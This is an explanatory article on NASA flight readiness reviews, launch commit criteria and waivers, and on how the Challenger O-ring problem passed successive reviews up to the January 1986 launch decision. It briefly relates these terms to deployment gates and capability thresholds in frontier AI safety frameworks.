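# Flight readiness reviews, launch commit criteria and go/no-go decisions for AI deployment

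## Readiness reviews, launch commit criteria and go/no-go polls

A flight readiness review is a formal meeting at which managers and contractors certify that a spacecraft, its crew and its ground systems are ready to fly. NASA, the US space agency, holds these reviews in the weeks before a launch. During the countdown, the launch team checks the weather and the state of the vehicle against written limits called launch commit criteria. Near the end, a manager asks named people whether they are "go" or "no-go". Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have set up their own checkpoints, where a model must meet stated conditions before it goes further. Decisions about both rockets and models raise the questions of who has the authority to say no and what happens when the written criteria do not settle the case.

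Much of what outsiders know about the NASA system comes from the investigation of the Challenger accident. On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle broke apart soon after liftoff on mission 51-L, and its crew of seven died. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces the launch decision step by step and also describes how the procedure worked on an ordinary flight.

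### Four levels of review

A Shuttle consisted of the winged Orbiter that carried the crew, a large External Tank of liquid fuel, and two Solid Rocket Boosters. Different companies built these parts, including Rockwell International, which made the Orbiter, and Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors. Three NASA centers shared supervision. Johnson in Houston ran the overall program, Marshall in Alabama managed the boosters, and Kennedy in Florida prepared and launched the vehicle. NASA numbered its management levels from the top down, and a readiness review moved up from Level IV to Level I.

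The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, a senior official at NASA headquarters, opened the process with a directive that set the dates. At Level IV, each contractor then certified in writing that its part of the Shuttle was ready. These certificates went to Level III, the NASA project managers at Johnson and Marshall. Marshall's managers also had to present their case to their center director. At Kennedy, the center director chaired a separate review of the launch facilities.

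Level II was the program manager at Johnson, who in January 1986 was Arnold Aldrich. At this level, every part of the program endorsed the Certification of Flight Readiness, a signed statement that it had satisfactorily completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout. The statement included the contractors' assurance that design and performance were up to standard. The Level I review followed about two weeks before launch, chaired by the Associate Administrator, then Jesse Moore. Those attending were the NASA Chief Engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors.

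The readiness process for 51-L took about six weeks. Moore announced the schedule on December 13, 1985. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the company's certificate for the boosters on January 9. On January 15, Kilminster and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, signed the endorsement, and Moore held the Level I review. On January 23, Moore declared the mission ready to fly, but even this top-level certification was conditional on the closeout of open work and a few remaining action items, and on a satisfactory countdown.

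Reviewers at Level I could not re-examine an entire Shuttle, so they relied on what the lower levels had passed up and spent their time mainly on what had changed since earlier flights. The NASA team that studied the pre-launch work after the accident called this the "delta" approach and saw two weaknesses in it. A review of changes might never reveal a fault in the original engineering, and an anomaly that recurred flight after flight tended to look less important each time someone reported it. The team also judged that NASA had followed its procedures for 51-L correctly, which makes the criticism more serious, because better compliance would not have helped.

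### Critical items, constraints and waivers

NASA kept a Critical Items List to direct attention to components whose failure could destroy the vehicle. "Criticality 1" meant a component without a backup, whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the Shuttle. "Criticality 1R" (the R stands for redundant) covered hardware with a backup, where disaster would follow only if the whole element failed, including the backup. The rating could depend on a single engineering judgment. Each joint between booster segments had two rubber sealing rings (O-rings), and NASA rated the joint 1R as long as its managers believed that the second ring would hold if the first failed. The Commission recounts that Marshall changed the rating to 1 in December 1982.

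Components on the list could still fly, and every Shuttle flew with many Criticality 1 items. Reviewers used the rating to decide what to examine most closely. A launch constraint was a recorded problem that blocked the launch until someone resolved or formally waived it. Resolving a constraint means removing the problem or showing that it does not matter. A waiver is a documented decision by an authorized person to proceed although a requirement is not met, and it leaves the hardware unchanged.

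Waivers can be reasonable, since no one can write requirements that fit every case and some departures are harmless. Before 51-L, NASA staff processed several waivers only because ground equipment for payloads stood in different places on Kennedy's two launch pads. Waivers are riskier when the person who grants them is close to the problem and nobody else hears of them. Mulloy imposed a constraint over the booster seals in 1985, then waived it six times in a row before 51-L, while neither Aldrich nor Moore knew the constraint existed. The Commission found that no system had required all levels of management to consider constraints and their waivers.

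### The last two days

Forty-eight hours before launch, responsibility for the Shuttle's readiness passed to a Mission Management Team, which Moore's directive set up separately for each flight. The team stayed on call until the crew had left the Orbiter after landing. A day before launch it held the L-1 meeting, where members closed out open work and any actions left from the readiness review, discussed new or continuing anomalies, and heard a weather forecast for the launch site and the emergency landing sites abroad. Senior managers regularly asked people to report anything new that came up after the readiness review, right up to launch.

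The Launch Director at Kennedy and the Flight Director ordinarily worked within guidelines fixed beforehand. According to NASA's review, issues outside those guidelines went to the Mission Management Team, which could also recommend changes to launch rules and to "redlines", the limits on individual systems. The team, a standing group of managers, discussed these issues and advised the program manager. How well this worked depended on whether the problem reached the team.

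Launch commit criteria are written limits, on temperature, wind or pressure for example, that the vehicle and its surroundings must meet during the countdown. Engineers set them in advance, when there is time to debate them and before a fueled rocket is on the pad. Gene Thomas, the Launch Director for 51-L, described them to the Commission as the controlling document for most launch decisions.

Some of the criteria were advisory. Managers had to discuss a breach of an advisory criterion but could then go ahead, whereas they needed a waiver to breach a hard one. One advisory criterion limited the weather in which ships could recover the spent boosters from the Atlantic. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the weather there was worse than the limit. Mulloy told Aldrich that NASA would probably lose the boosters' parachutes, and Aldrich decided to proceed. Reasonable people might do the same,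 since the breach put equipment at risk and not the crew.

Certification, commit criteria and authority are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about Challenger depends on distinguishing them. Certification establishes whether a vehicle, as designed and built, is fit to fly, using evidence from months or years of tests and earlier flights. Commit criteria determine whether it can launch at a given moment, and the launch team checks them by reading instruments. Authority is about who makes the decision.

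Launch-day conditions could still keep a certified Shuttle on the ground. On January 27, 1986, the Mission Management Team called off that day's attempt to launch Challenger because of crosswinds, which cast no doubt on the vehicle itself. It is more dangerous when every reading is within limits but the certification was based on a mistake, or when the condition that matters has no limit. In January 1986, no launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the booster joints.

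An engineer worried about something of that kind had no rule to point to, so the decision depended on who had authority. For the boosters, the decision chain ran from Mulloy to Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects, then to Aldrich and then to Moore. William Lucas, Marshall's director, was not in it. Reinartz kept Lucas informed but answered to Aldrich in Houston on launch decisions, and Lucas testified that he had never reported to Aldrich. Someone as senior as Lucas could therefore know of a concern and have no formal duty to pass it on.

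In a go/no-go poll, the manager in charge names each party in turn, and each answers aloud. Polls happen at several stages. After the crosswinds on January 27, for example, managers polled the responsible staff on whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible and asked them to name any constraints. The format is deliberately crude because an engineer's real opinion usually comes with qualifications, and managers can hear the same qualified statement as consent or as refusal. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, said that at the launch conferences he had attended, people were either go or no-go, and "maybe" was not an answer.

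### Rules now in force

NASA still works this way when it buys a commercial rocket to carry one of its spacecraft. The governing directive is *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), which the agency revalidated in April 2025. It sets out four steps.

| Step | Time before launch | Who leads it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Vehicle Readiness Review | About 30 to 60 days | Manager of the Launch Services Program | Whether to start joining spacecraft and rocket |
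| Flight Readiness Review | 3 to 12 days | NASA Launch Manager | Whether to start final launch preparations |
| Launch Readiness Review | At least 1 day | Director for Launch Services, or the program manager as delegate | Whether to begin the countdown |
| Final Commit-to-Launch Poll | About 5 minutes | NASA Launch Manager | Whether to enter the terminal count, the last stretch of the countdown |

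At the end of the Launch Readiness Review, officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. The signers include the program manager, the Launch Manager, the spacecraft's mission director, the rocket company's representative, a launch range official, and two "independent technical authorities", one for engineering and one for safety. The technical authorities also take part in the final poll. Everyone polled must answer "Go" before the count can continue, so any one of them can stop the launch at this stage, whether a safety official or a manager. The Launch Manager gives NASA's "Go" to the rocket company only after everyone polled has answered "Go".

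The directive also prohibits anyone from waiving a mandatory launch constraint once the terminal count has started. Anyone who wants an exception has to request it earlier, when there is still time to examine the reasons. If a constraint is breached in the final minutes, the rocket does not launch. However, the directive does not define which constraints are mandatory. Someone has to decide that beforehand, and the strength of the prohibition depends on which constraints they choose.

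The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches, and since March 2026 it has done all its launch and reentry licensing under a single rule, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). Part 450 is meant to protect the public, whereas NASA's directive is meant to secure the success of a mission.

Section 450.165 of the rule requires the operator to write and follow a list of flight commit criteria for each launch, meaning every condition that must hold before flight to keep the launch within the rule's safety limits. The official text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The list must cover surveillance of the surrounding land, sea and air, the weather, the readiness of safety-critical systems, and any other controls required by the operator's safety analyses. Applicants submit the list with their license application, so the regulator sees the criteria well before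 anyone is under pressure to launch. Section 450.159 requires the operator to verify each criterion before flight and to be able to return the vehicle to a safe state after an aborted countdown.

Collision avoidance shows how an analysis becomes a launch criterion. The operator must either keep the chance of hitting an inhabitable object, such as a space station, to no more than one in a million, or keep the rocket a set distance away, 200 kilometers in the simplest version. A federal body calculates which launch times would break the chosen limit. The operator must have the results at least three hours before the launch window opens and may not launch at those times. Commit criteria are often a substitute for a sturdier design. For lightning, for example, operators can either write criteria that keep the rocket away from it or build a rocket whose safety-critical systems are protected against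 a strike.

These provisions look stable for now. The FAA proposed three changes to Part 450 in November 2026, but they concern flight abort and the analysis of accidents with multiple casualties (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026).

### Burden of proof

Any such system needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive, and the burden of proof determines that default. Doubt stops the launch if those who want to launch must show that it is safe, but not if those who object must show that it is dangerous. Part 450 puts the burden on the operator, who must confirm every criterion before flight. Shuttle reviews also normally put it on those who wanted to fly.

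On the morning of the Challenger launch there was thick ice on the launch tower, and Rockwell's engineers could not predict where it would go when the engines lit. John Peller, the company's vice president of engineering, thought serious damage to the Orbiter was unlikely but could not rule it out. He never used the words "no-go", but recalled telling NASA that "we cannot prove it is safe". Under the usual burden of proof that would have been an objection, but NASA's managers, who had calculations showing that falling ice would miss the Orbiter, did not treat it as one. The Commission found that Rockwell had been ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident. But it called the decision to launch questionable, because NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

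### The equivalent terms for AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its developer may have a safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it requires before it trains, uses or releases a model. These frameworks commonly describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring and tighter security. A deployment gate is a point a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and someone approves. Unlike a rocket, which launches once, a model can be deployed in stages, so a developer can place one gate before internal deployment, when its own staff start using the model, and another before public release.

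## How the O-ring problem passed the Shuttle's reviews, 1977 to January 1986

Hot gas leaking through a joint in the right Solid Rocket Booster destroyed Challenger. Engineers at Marshall had objected to the design of that joint since 1977, and boosters had come back from at least 14 of the 24 earlier flights with heated or burned seals. NASA managers discussed the damage at many readiness reviews and cleared the next flight every time. The fullest account of what each review heard is the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, which is Appendix H of the accident report. (The Presidential Commission usually goes by the name of its chairman, William Rogers.)

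### The joint and its two seals

Each booster motor carried its fuel in four steel segments, stacked end to end. The tang, a tongue on the edge of one segment, fitted into the clevis, a slot on the next, and pins held the two together. Engineers called these field joints because crews assembled them at Kennedy. Another joint attached the nozzle to the case. Both kinds of joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary ring nearer the burning fuel and a secondary ring behind it, and putty to shield both rings from the heat.

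The rings had to move to seal the joint. At ignition, rising pressure would push the putty toward the primary ring and compress the air in between, and that air would force the ring into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would drive the secondary ring into its own gap. Thiokol had adapted the design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* points out that the insulation in a Titan joint fitted tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off its single O-ring, whereas Thiokol designed the Shuttle's rings to take the pressure themselves, with only putty in front of them.

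Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, it could cause erosion, in which a jet of gas comes through a hole in the putty and burns away part of a ring. It could also cause blow-by, in which gas gets past a ring that has not yet sealed and leaves soot behind. Blow-by removes rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described blow-by as a race between the ring eroding and sealing.

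The pressure of ignition also bent the tang and the clevis away from each other, an effect called joint rotation. The gap widened within a fraction of a second, and the rings had to spring back fast enough to stay in contact with the metal. In August 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol sent Marshall the company's estimates of whether the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. It very probably would in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to between 170 and 330, and had only a small chance from 330 to 600. The joint therefore had a dependable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds, so there was evidence both for and against calling it redundant.

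### Objections before the first flight

Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joint. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure, and the joint instead opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to check.

Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesigned tang. He then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which John Miller, head of Marshall's solid motor branch, signed. The second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and pointed out that rotation could pull the secondary ring completely off its sealing surface. Both went to Glenn Eudy, the chief engineer for the motor, and the Commission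 found no reply. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one of them, Precision Rubber Products, said the gap was larger than any they had experience with and suggested considering another type of seal. Apparently nobody sent Thiokol the memos, and no records show that it heard about the visits.

In 1980 a NASA committee on the Shuttle's fitness to fly asked for full-scale firings with propellant at 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and a burst test with one O-ring removed. Program staff replied that the tests already done or planned were enough, and in September the committee's propulsion panel judged the motor's certification satisfactory. From then on the joint was part of the approved design, and under the "delta" approach reviewers had little reason to re-examine it unless a flight damaged it.

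### A component without a backup

The Critical Items List of November 1980 rated the joint Criticality 1R, although according to the same entry, the backup could not be verified once pressure in the motor passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum. Aldrich told the Commission that such wording described a Criticality 1 item. Marshall's managers changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982 because of further tests that year.

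The new rating broke a program rule that subsystems must be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. Mulloy, the booster project manager, chaired the Marshall board that approved the change in January 1983. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager at Johnson, approved it after a telephone conversation with Mulloy, without convening the board that controlled program requirements, according to the Rogers Commission's *Supporting Charts and Documents Referred to During The Commission Investigation and Report*. On March 17, Mulloy told the Level I review for the sixth flight, STS-6, about the pending change but listed it as not being an open item. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on March 28, a week before the flight. Weeks later said that people in the program considered the boosters "one of the least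 worrisome things we had".

Those who approved the waiver still believed that the second O-ring provided a backup. Lunney and Mulloy both held that it would fail to back up the first only in the worst-case combination of part dimensions. Mulloy told the Commission that in every joint flown except one on STS-4, the second ring had stayed partly compressed after the motor reached pressure. But neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver limited the risk to the worst case, and the calculations behind that limit covered the geometry of the metal and did not include how slowly cold rubber springs back. The joint officially had no backup from December 1982, but for three years managers defended flights partly by saying that it had one.

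### How erosion became acceptable

The first O-ring erosion in flight appeared on STS-2 in November 1981. It was 0.053 inches deep, the deepest found in a field joint before the accident, but nobody raised it in the reviews for the next flight, and Marshall did not give it a number in its problem-tracking system. The table shows the damage to the field and nozzle joints, and what was reported about it to Level I, the top review, before a later flight. Depths are the worst for each kind of joint.

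| Flight | Damage found afterward | What Level I heard |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint erosion, 0.053 in | Nothing |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Heat on nozzle joint rings | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion: field 0.040 in, nozzle 0.039 in | Erosion "acceptable" |
| 41-C, April 1984 | Nozzle erosion, 0.034 in; heat on a field joint ring | Nothing |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Erosion: field 0.028 in, nozzle 0.046 in; first blow-by past a primary ring | Erosion "allowable" |
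| 51-C, January 1985 | Field erosion, 0.038 in; blow-by in four joints; heat on a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | Nozzle erosion, 0.068 in | Nothing |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle erosion: primary ring 0.171 in, secondary 0.032 in | Problem "closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzle erosion, 0.023 in; blow-by | Nothing |
| 51-F, July 1985 | Heat on a nozzle joint ring | No nozzle ring damage |
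| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle erosion, 0.064 in | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, 0.075 in; blow-by in two field joints | Nozzle erosion within accepted experience |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Nozzle erosion, 0.039 in; blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Erosion: field 0.004 in, nozzle 0.011 in; blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The argument for flying with erosion dates from March 1984, after flight 41-B. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring before the ring sealed and stopped the flow. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held three times the motor's pressure. Thiokol and Mulloy presented this case at the Marshall reviews, and Mulloy presented it to Level I at the end of March. Level I approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

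The gap between the two figures was 0.005 inches, a margin of about 5 percent. Later hot-gas tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches, but the reviewers in 1984 did not have those results. The calculation was also weak. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, told Mulloy that the measurements used to build the model scattered by a factor of two on either side of its line, so a prediction could easily be half the true figure. An error of that size would have been many times larger than the margin. The exchange, in *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), shows that Mulloy had not known about the scatter.

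People also raised doubts at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall reported that Ray disputed Thiokol's figures for joint rotation and called the company's plan to solve the problem "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy that the joint seemed more likely to fail than Titan's. Level I asked Mulloy for a formal review of the seals but classed the request as outside the readiness review, so the next flight did not have to wait for the answer. Thiokol gave its full response in August 1985, nine flights later.

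A test meant to make the joint safer was probably making the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to blow holes through the putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage went from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Mulloy objected, fairly, that the putty and the shape of reused segments had changed too, but he accepted that the leak check could cause holes. The check also pushed the primary ring the wrong way, and a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives concluded that Challenger's ring was probably on the wrong side of its groove at the start.

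### The cold launch of January 1985

Mission 51-C lifted off on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at a calculated 53 degrees, the coldest yet, and had the worst blow-by of any flight up to then. A Thiokol chart reproduced in the Rogers Commission's hearings volume records a path through the putty and past the primary ring in one field joint, with blackened grease between the rings. In another field joint, heat reached the secondary ring for the first time.

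On January 31 Mulloy sent an urgent message demanding that the next readiness review cover every case of erosion and blow-by and the reasons for accepting them. Thiokol delivered its most detailed analysis so far on February 8. For the first time the company named temperature as a factor, writing that "low temperature enhanced probability of blow-by". It also wrote that the next flight could show the same behavior, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Four days later Mulloy and Thiokol took a slightly shorter, 18-page version to Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office. It still included the remark about temperature.

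By the Level I review on February 21, Mulloy had cut the analysis to a brief entry that described the blow-by as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and referred back to the 1984 review. He later explained that Level I reviews generally ran for four hours, so each level had to summarize for the one above, and senior managers could always ask to hear more. This explains why the entry was short, but not why it left out the one new finding, about temperature, and kept an appeal to redundancy that contradicted the joint's official rating.

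Thiokol followed up with bench tests of how well the rubber recovered its shape as the metal moved away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The company had these results in June 1985 and described them to Marshall in August.

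Field joints were also damaged more often on colder flights. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees or colder had damage to a field joint, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or warmer. The last of the four cold flights was in January 1986, but the pattern would have been visible without it. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the comparison.

### The constraint and its six waivers

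Reviews often took place before anyone had inspected the previous flight's hardware. Mission 51-B flew on April 29, 1985, and Thiokol did not open its left nozzle joint until June 25, by which time another Shuttle had flown. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had also eroded.

Mulloy said the ring had been defective from the start and the leak check on that joint, done at only 100 psi, had missed the defect. He said checks at 200 psi would prevent a repeat. Thiokol also extended its model to cover a primary ring that did not seal, and calculated that the secondary would then lose at most 0.075 inches. On July 2, Mulloy presented the problem to Level I as "closed".

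Eight days later Marshall's tracking system recorded a launch constraint on the same problem, but only for the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Mulloy had not put one on the field joint too, since the damage had cast doubt on the analysis for both. Mulloy answered that the field joints were already getting the stronger leak check, and that the old limit of 0.090 inches remained correct for a ring that sealed. But the damage had raised doubts about whether the primary ring would seal.

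Mulloy then waived the constraint for 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. Before each flight, Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project under him, presented the reasons for going ahead. Rogers described this as "you put it on and you take it off", and Mulloy agreed. Under Marshall's 1980 guidelines, a critical problem stayed a constraint until someone had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy instead considered at each review whether the latest damage lay within the "experience base", the range already seen in flights and tests, and he acknowledged that the damage might happen again.

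Mulloy could have refused to accept the O-ring erosion. In 1983, after severe erosion inside the nozzle on STS-8, some people thought STS-9 could fly with the nozzles it had. Mulloy disagreed, and NASA rolled the Shuttle back from the pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the launch by about two months. He judged O-ring erosion against earlier flights, and each safe landing added to that experience. Erosion of 0.064 inches on 51-I and 0.075 inches on 61-A was accepted as familiar.

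NASA's rules required Marshall to take launch constraints to Level II, the program manager. Mulloy testified that he had raised the recurring erosion at the higher reviews but had never used the words "launch constraint". Russell and Robert Ebeling, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, had not realized there was a formal constraint. Wear could not say how many constraints he had waived in total when asked.

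### Warnings inside Thiokol

After the 51-B damage, Thiokol's engineers began to put their fears in writing. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team, and Lund announced one on August 20. Two days later Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural design, called the problem "acute" and recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk.

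On August 19, between those memos, Thiokol and Marshall managers had briefed NASA headquarters (Level I). The briefing was outside the readiness reviews, and it was the most complete account of the problem that headquarters ever received. The managers listed all the erosion to date and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but they advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200 psi leak check and met requirements for cleanliness and squeeze. Headquarters let flights continue. The Commission later judged that the history presented was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

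The seal team struggled to get parts and help. Ebeling opened a report on October 1 with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team "by every possible means". Boisjoly made a similar complaint three days later. Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, called a meeting and believed matters improved afterward, though he refused to let the team bypass the handling rules for flight hardware. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He said so to colleagues on the team but, as he told the Commission, "not to the right people".

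### The 51-L reviews

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although Thiokol was still looking for a solution. When asked why he had drafted the request, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." He said Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Wear had complained in writing about slow closures, but said he had meant that Thiokol should solve the problems faster. Boisjoly defended the request as bookkeeping, because the seal team was following the issue anyway and the readiness reviews covered it.

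Mulloy and Wear testified that they had decided not to close the problem, but nobody answered Thiokol's letter, and the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed. The readiness reviews relied on that system's list, which a quality representative normally used to alert Wear's and Mulloy's review boards to open problems. They received no alert for 51-L. Thiokol had thought it safe to drop the problem from one system because the problem would still be flagged through the other. Mulloy said he still regarded the constraint as in force and had in effect waived it a seventh time, but no record of that waiver exists.

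The Marshall boards for 51-L met on January 3, 8 and 13, 1986, before anyone could inspect the boosters from 61-C, which flew on January 12. At the Level I review on January 15, Mulloy nevertheless reported "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" and "No Major Problems or Issues". Inspectors later found erosion in a 61-C field joint and blow-by in a nozzle joint. Neither Kilminster's certificate nor the endorsement that he and Mulloy signed mentioned the O-rings. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reports that the readiness papers for 51-L were several inches thick and did not mention the problem. Mulloy said he had reported the 61-C erosion at the L-1 meeting on January 25, but the Commission found that no technical issues had come up there. Thiokol's engineers raised concerns about the cold two days later, on the eve of the launch.

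At the hearing in May, Rogers asked whom Mulloy had told about the failed primary seal on 51-B. "Everyone, sir," Mulloy replied, adding that they had all known at the time of 51-L. This was partly true. Level I had heard about erosion in 1984 and several times in 1985, and headquarters had received the full history in August. But Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint, and nobody had told them of Thiokol's concern about cold. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 had he known that the seal had no backup. The Commission called it "disturbing" that officials had not conveyed the seriousness of the concern to Level I in the reviews, contrary to Mulloy's testimony.

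## The decision to launch Challenger, 27 and 28 January 1986

Lawrence Wear, a NASA manager at Marshall, was the first to ask about the cold. At about 1 p.m. on Monday, January 27, soon after crosswinds had stopped that day's launch attempt, he asked Boyd Brinton of Thiokol whether the company had any concerns about the temperatures forecast for the next morning, and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C. Brinton phoned the plant in Utah, and the argument that followed lasted until almost midnight. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes these events, and all times are in Eastern Standard Time.

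The Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m. to consider launching at 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. The team discussed drains, safety showers and the fire suppression system on the pad, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy had looked into the cold limits for the boosters' recovery batteries and the fuel modules of their steering system, and reported no constraint. The team told everyone to call if a problem came up.

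In Utah, Robert Ebeling gathered Thiokol's seal engineers at about 2:30. He recalled that they were adamant, because the forecast was "way below our data base". Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's motor project, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald obtained a newer forecast, which put the temperature at 22 degrees at about 6 a.m. and 26 degrees at launch. He told the Commission that he had asked for an engineering decision, not a program management one, and that he wanted the engineers to recommend a specific launch temperature and give their reasons.

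The first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., had a poor connection. Thiokol's staff thought the launch should wait until noon or later. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation to delay, while Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Lovingood phoned Reinartz at 6:30 to say that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Aldrich, the program manager in Houston. Reinartz did not call Aldrich. At about 7 p.m. he and Mulloy went to the motel room of Lucas, Marshall's director, and told him about Thiokol's concerns.

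### The 53-degree recommendation

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers went through about a dozen charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to move, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared the ring might still be unsealed after the first 170 milliseconds, when the secondary ring was no longer a dependable backup.

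Boisjoly's main evidence was flight 51-C, which had flown with its O-rings at 53°F. He had seen grease as black as coal behind the primary rings, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees of the joint. Someone on the line objected that 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the blow-by on 51-C was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, but that the conditions were moving "away from goodness".

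Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees. That was the coldest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown, and nobody had shown that the seals worked above it and failed below it. Mulloy asked Kilminster, the vice president responsible for the boosters, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice.

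Mulloy challenged the reasoning. He testified to the Commission that he had said blow-by had occurred at 75 degrees and the data showed no link to temperature. Cooling to 20 degrees would reduce the squeeze on the rings by only 0.003 inches, from about 0.038 inches, which would leave it above the 0.020-inch minimum. A ring had sealed in two bench tests at 30 degrees. He argued that if the primary ring was slow to seal, gas would press on the secondary ring and seal it before the joint opened.

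George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, agreed with this assessment and said he was appalled. Boisjoly and McDonald thought he meant the recommendation, but Hardy testified that he had meant Thiokol's interpretation of the data. Hardy also said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection.

Both sides accepted that cold would slow the primary ring, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Hardy argued that any gas passing the primary ring reaches the secondary at the same instant, so a long blow-by early in ignition should make the secondary more certain to seal. This holds only if the gas arrives early and the secondary ring is sound. Hardy acknowledged at the hearing that if pressure reached the primary ring a few hundred milliseconds late, the secondary might no longer be able to seal. Nobody on the call had discussed whether the putty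 could cause such a delay. The 30-degree tests could not settle the disagreement, because they used a full-size ring in a test device, not an actual joint.

The argument also relied on the second ring as a backup, although the Critical Items List no longer classified it as one. Mulloy had some basis for this, since according to the list's explanatory text, both rings worked at the first moment of pressure. But Sally Ride objected that senior officials up to Level I had signed off on a joint without a backup. She did not think engineers should be able to treat it as redundant the day before a launch without the same approval.

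### What the launch criteria said about temperature

The written criteria set a limit of 31 degrees for the air at the launch site and separate cold limits for items such as the recovery batteries, but none for the joints. Mulloy said the engineers working on the seals had been trying to reduce erosion and blow-by, and he doubted they had thought about launch criteria at all. He agreed with Ride that NASA lacked the data to know whether the joints needed a temperature limit or what it should be. The lack of a limit therefore did not mean that anyone had found the joints safe in the cold.

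McDonald also said that night that he understood the motor to be qualified for 40 to 90 degrees, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55 degrees. McDonald called that reading "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours even if the air around it was at 100 below zero. Mulloy saw no logic in accepting a minimum of 40 degrees from a company whose engineers had just recommended 53.

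A separate specification did require the motor to work in air at 31 degrees, but the coldest test Mulloy knew of that included both putty and O-rings was a motor firing at 40 degrees. Technicians had smoothed the putty by hand before such firings, but they did not do so before flights. The forecast of 26 degrees for 9:38 was below even the written limit for air temperature, so an on-time launch could have raised a problem with the criteria regardless of the seals.

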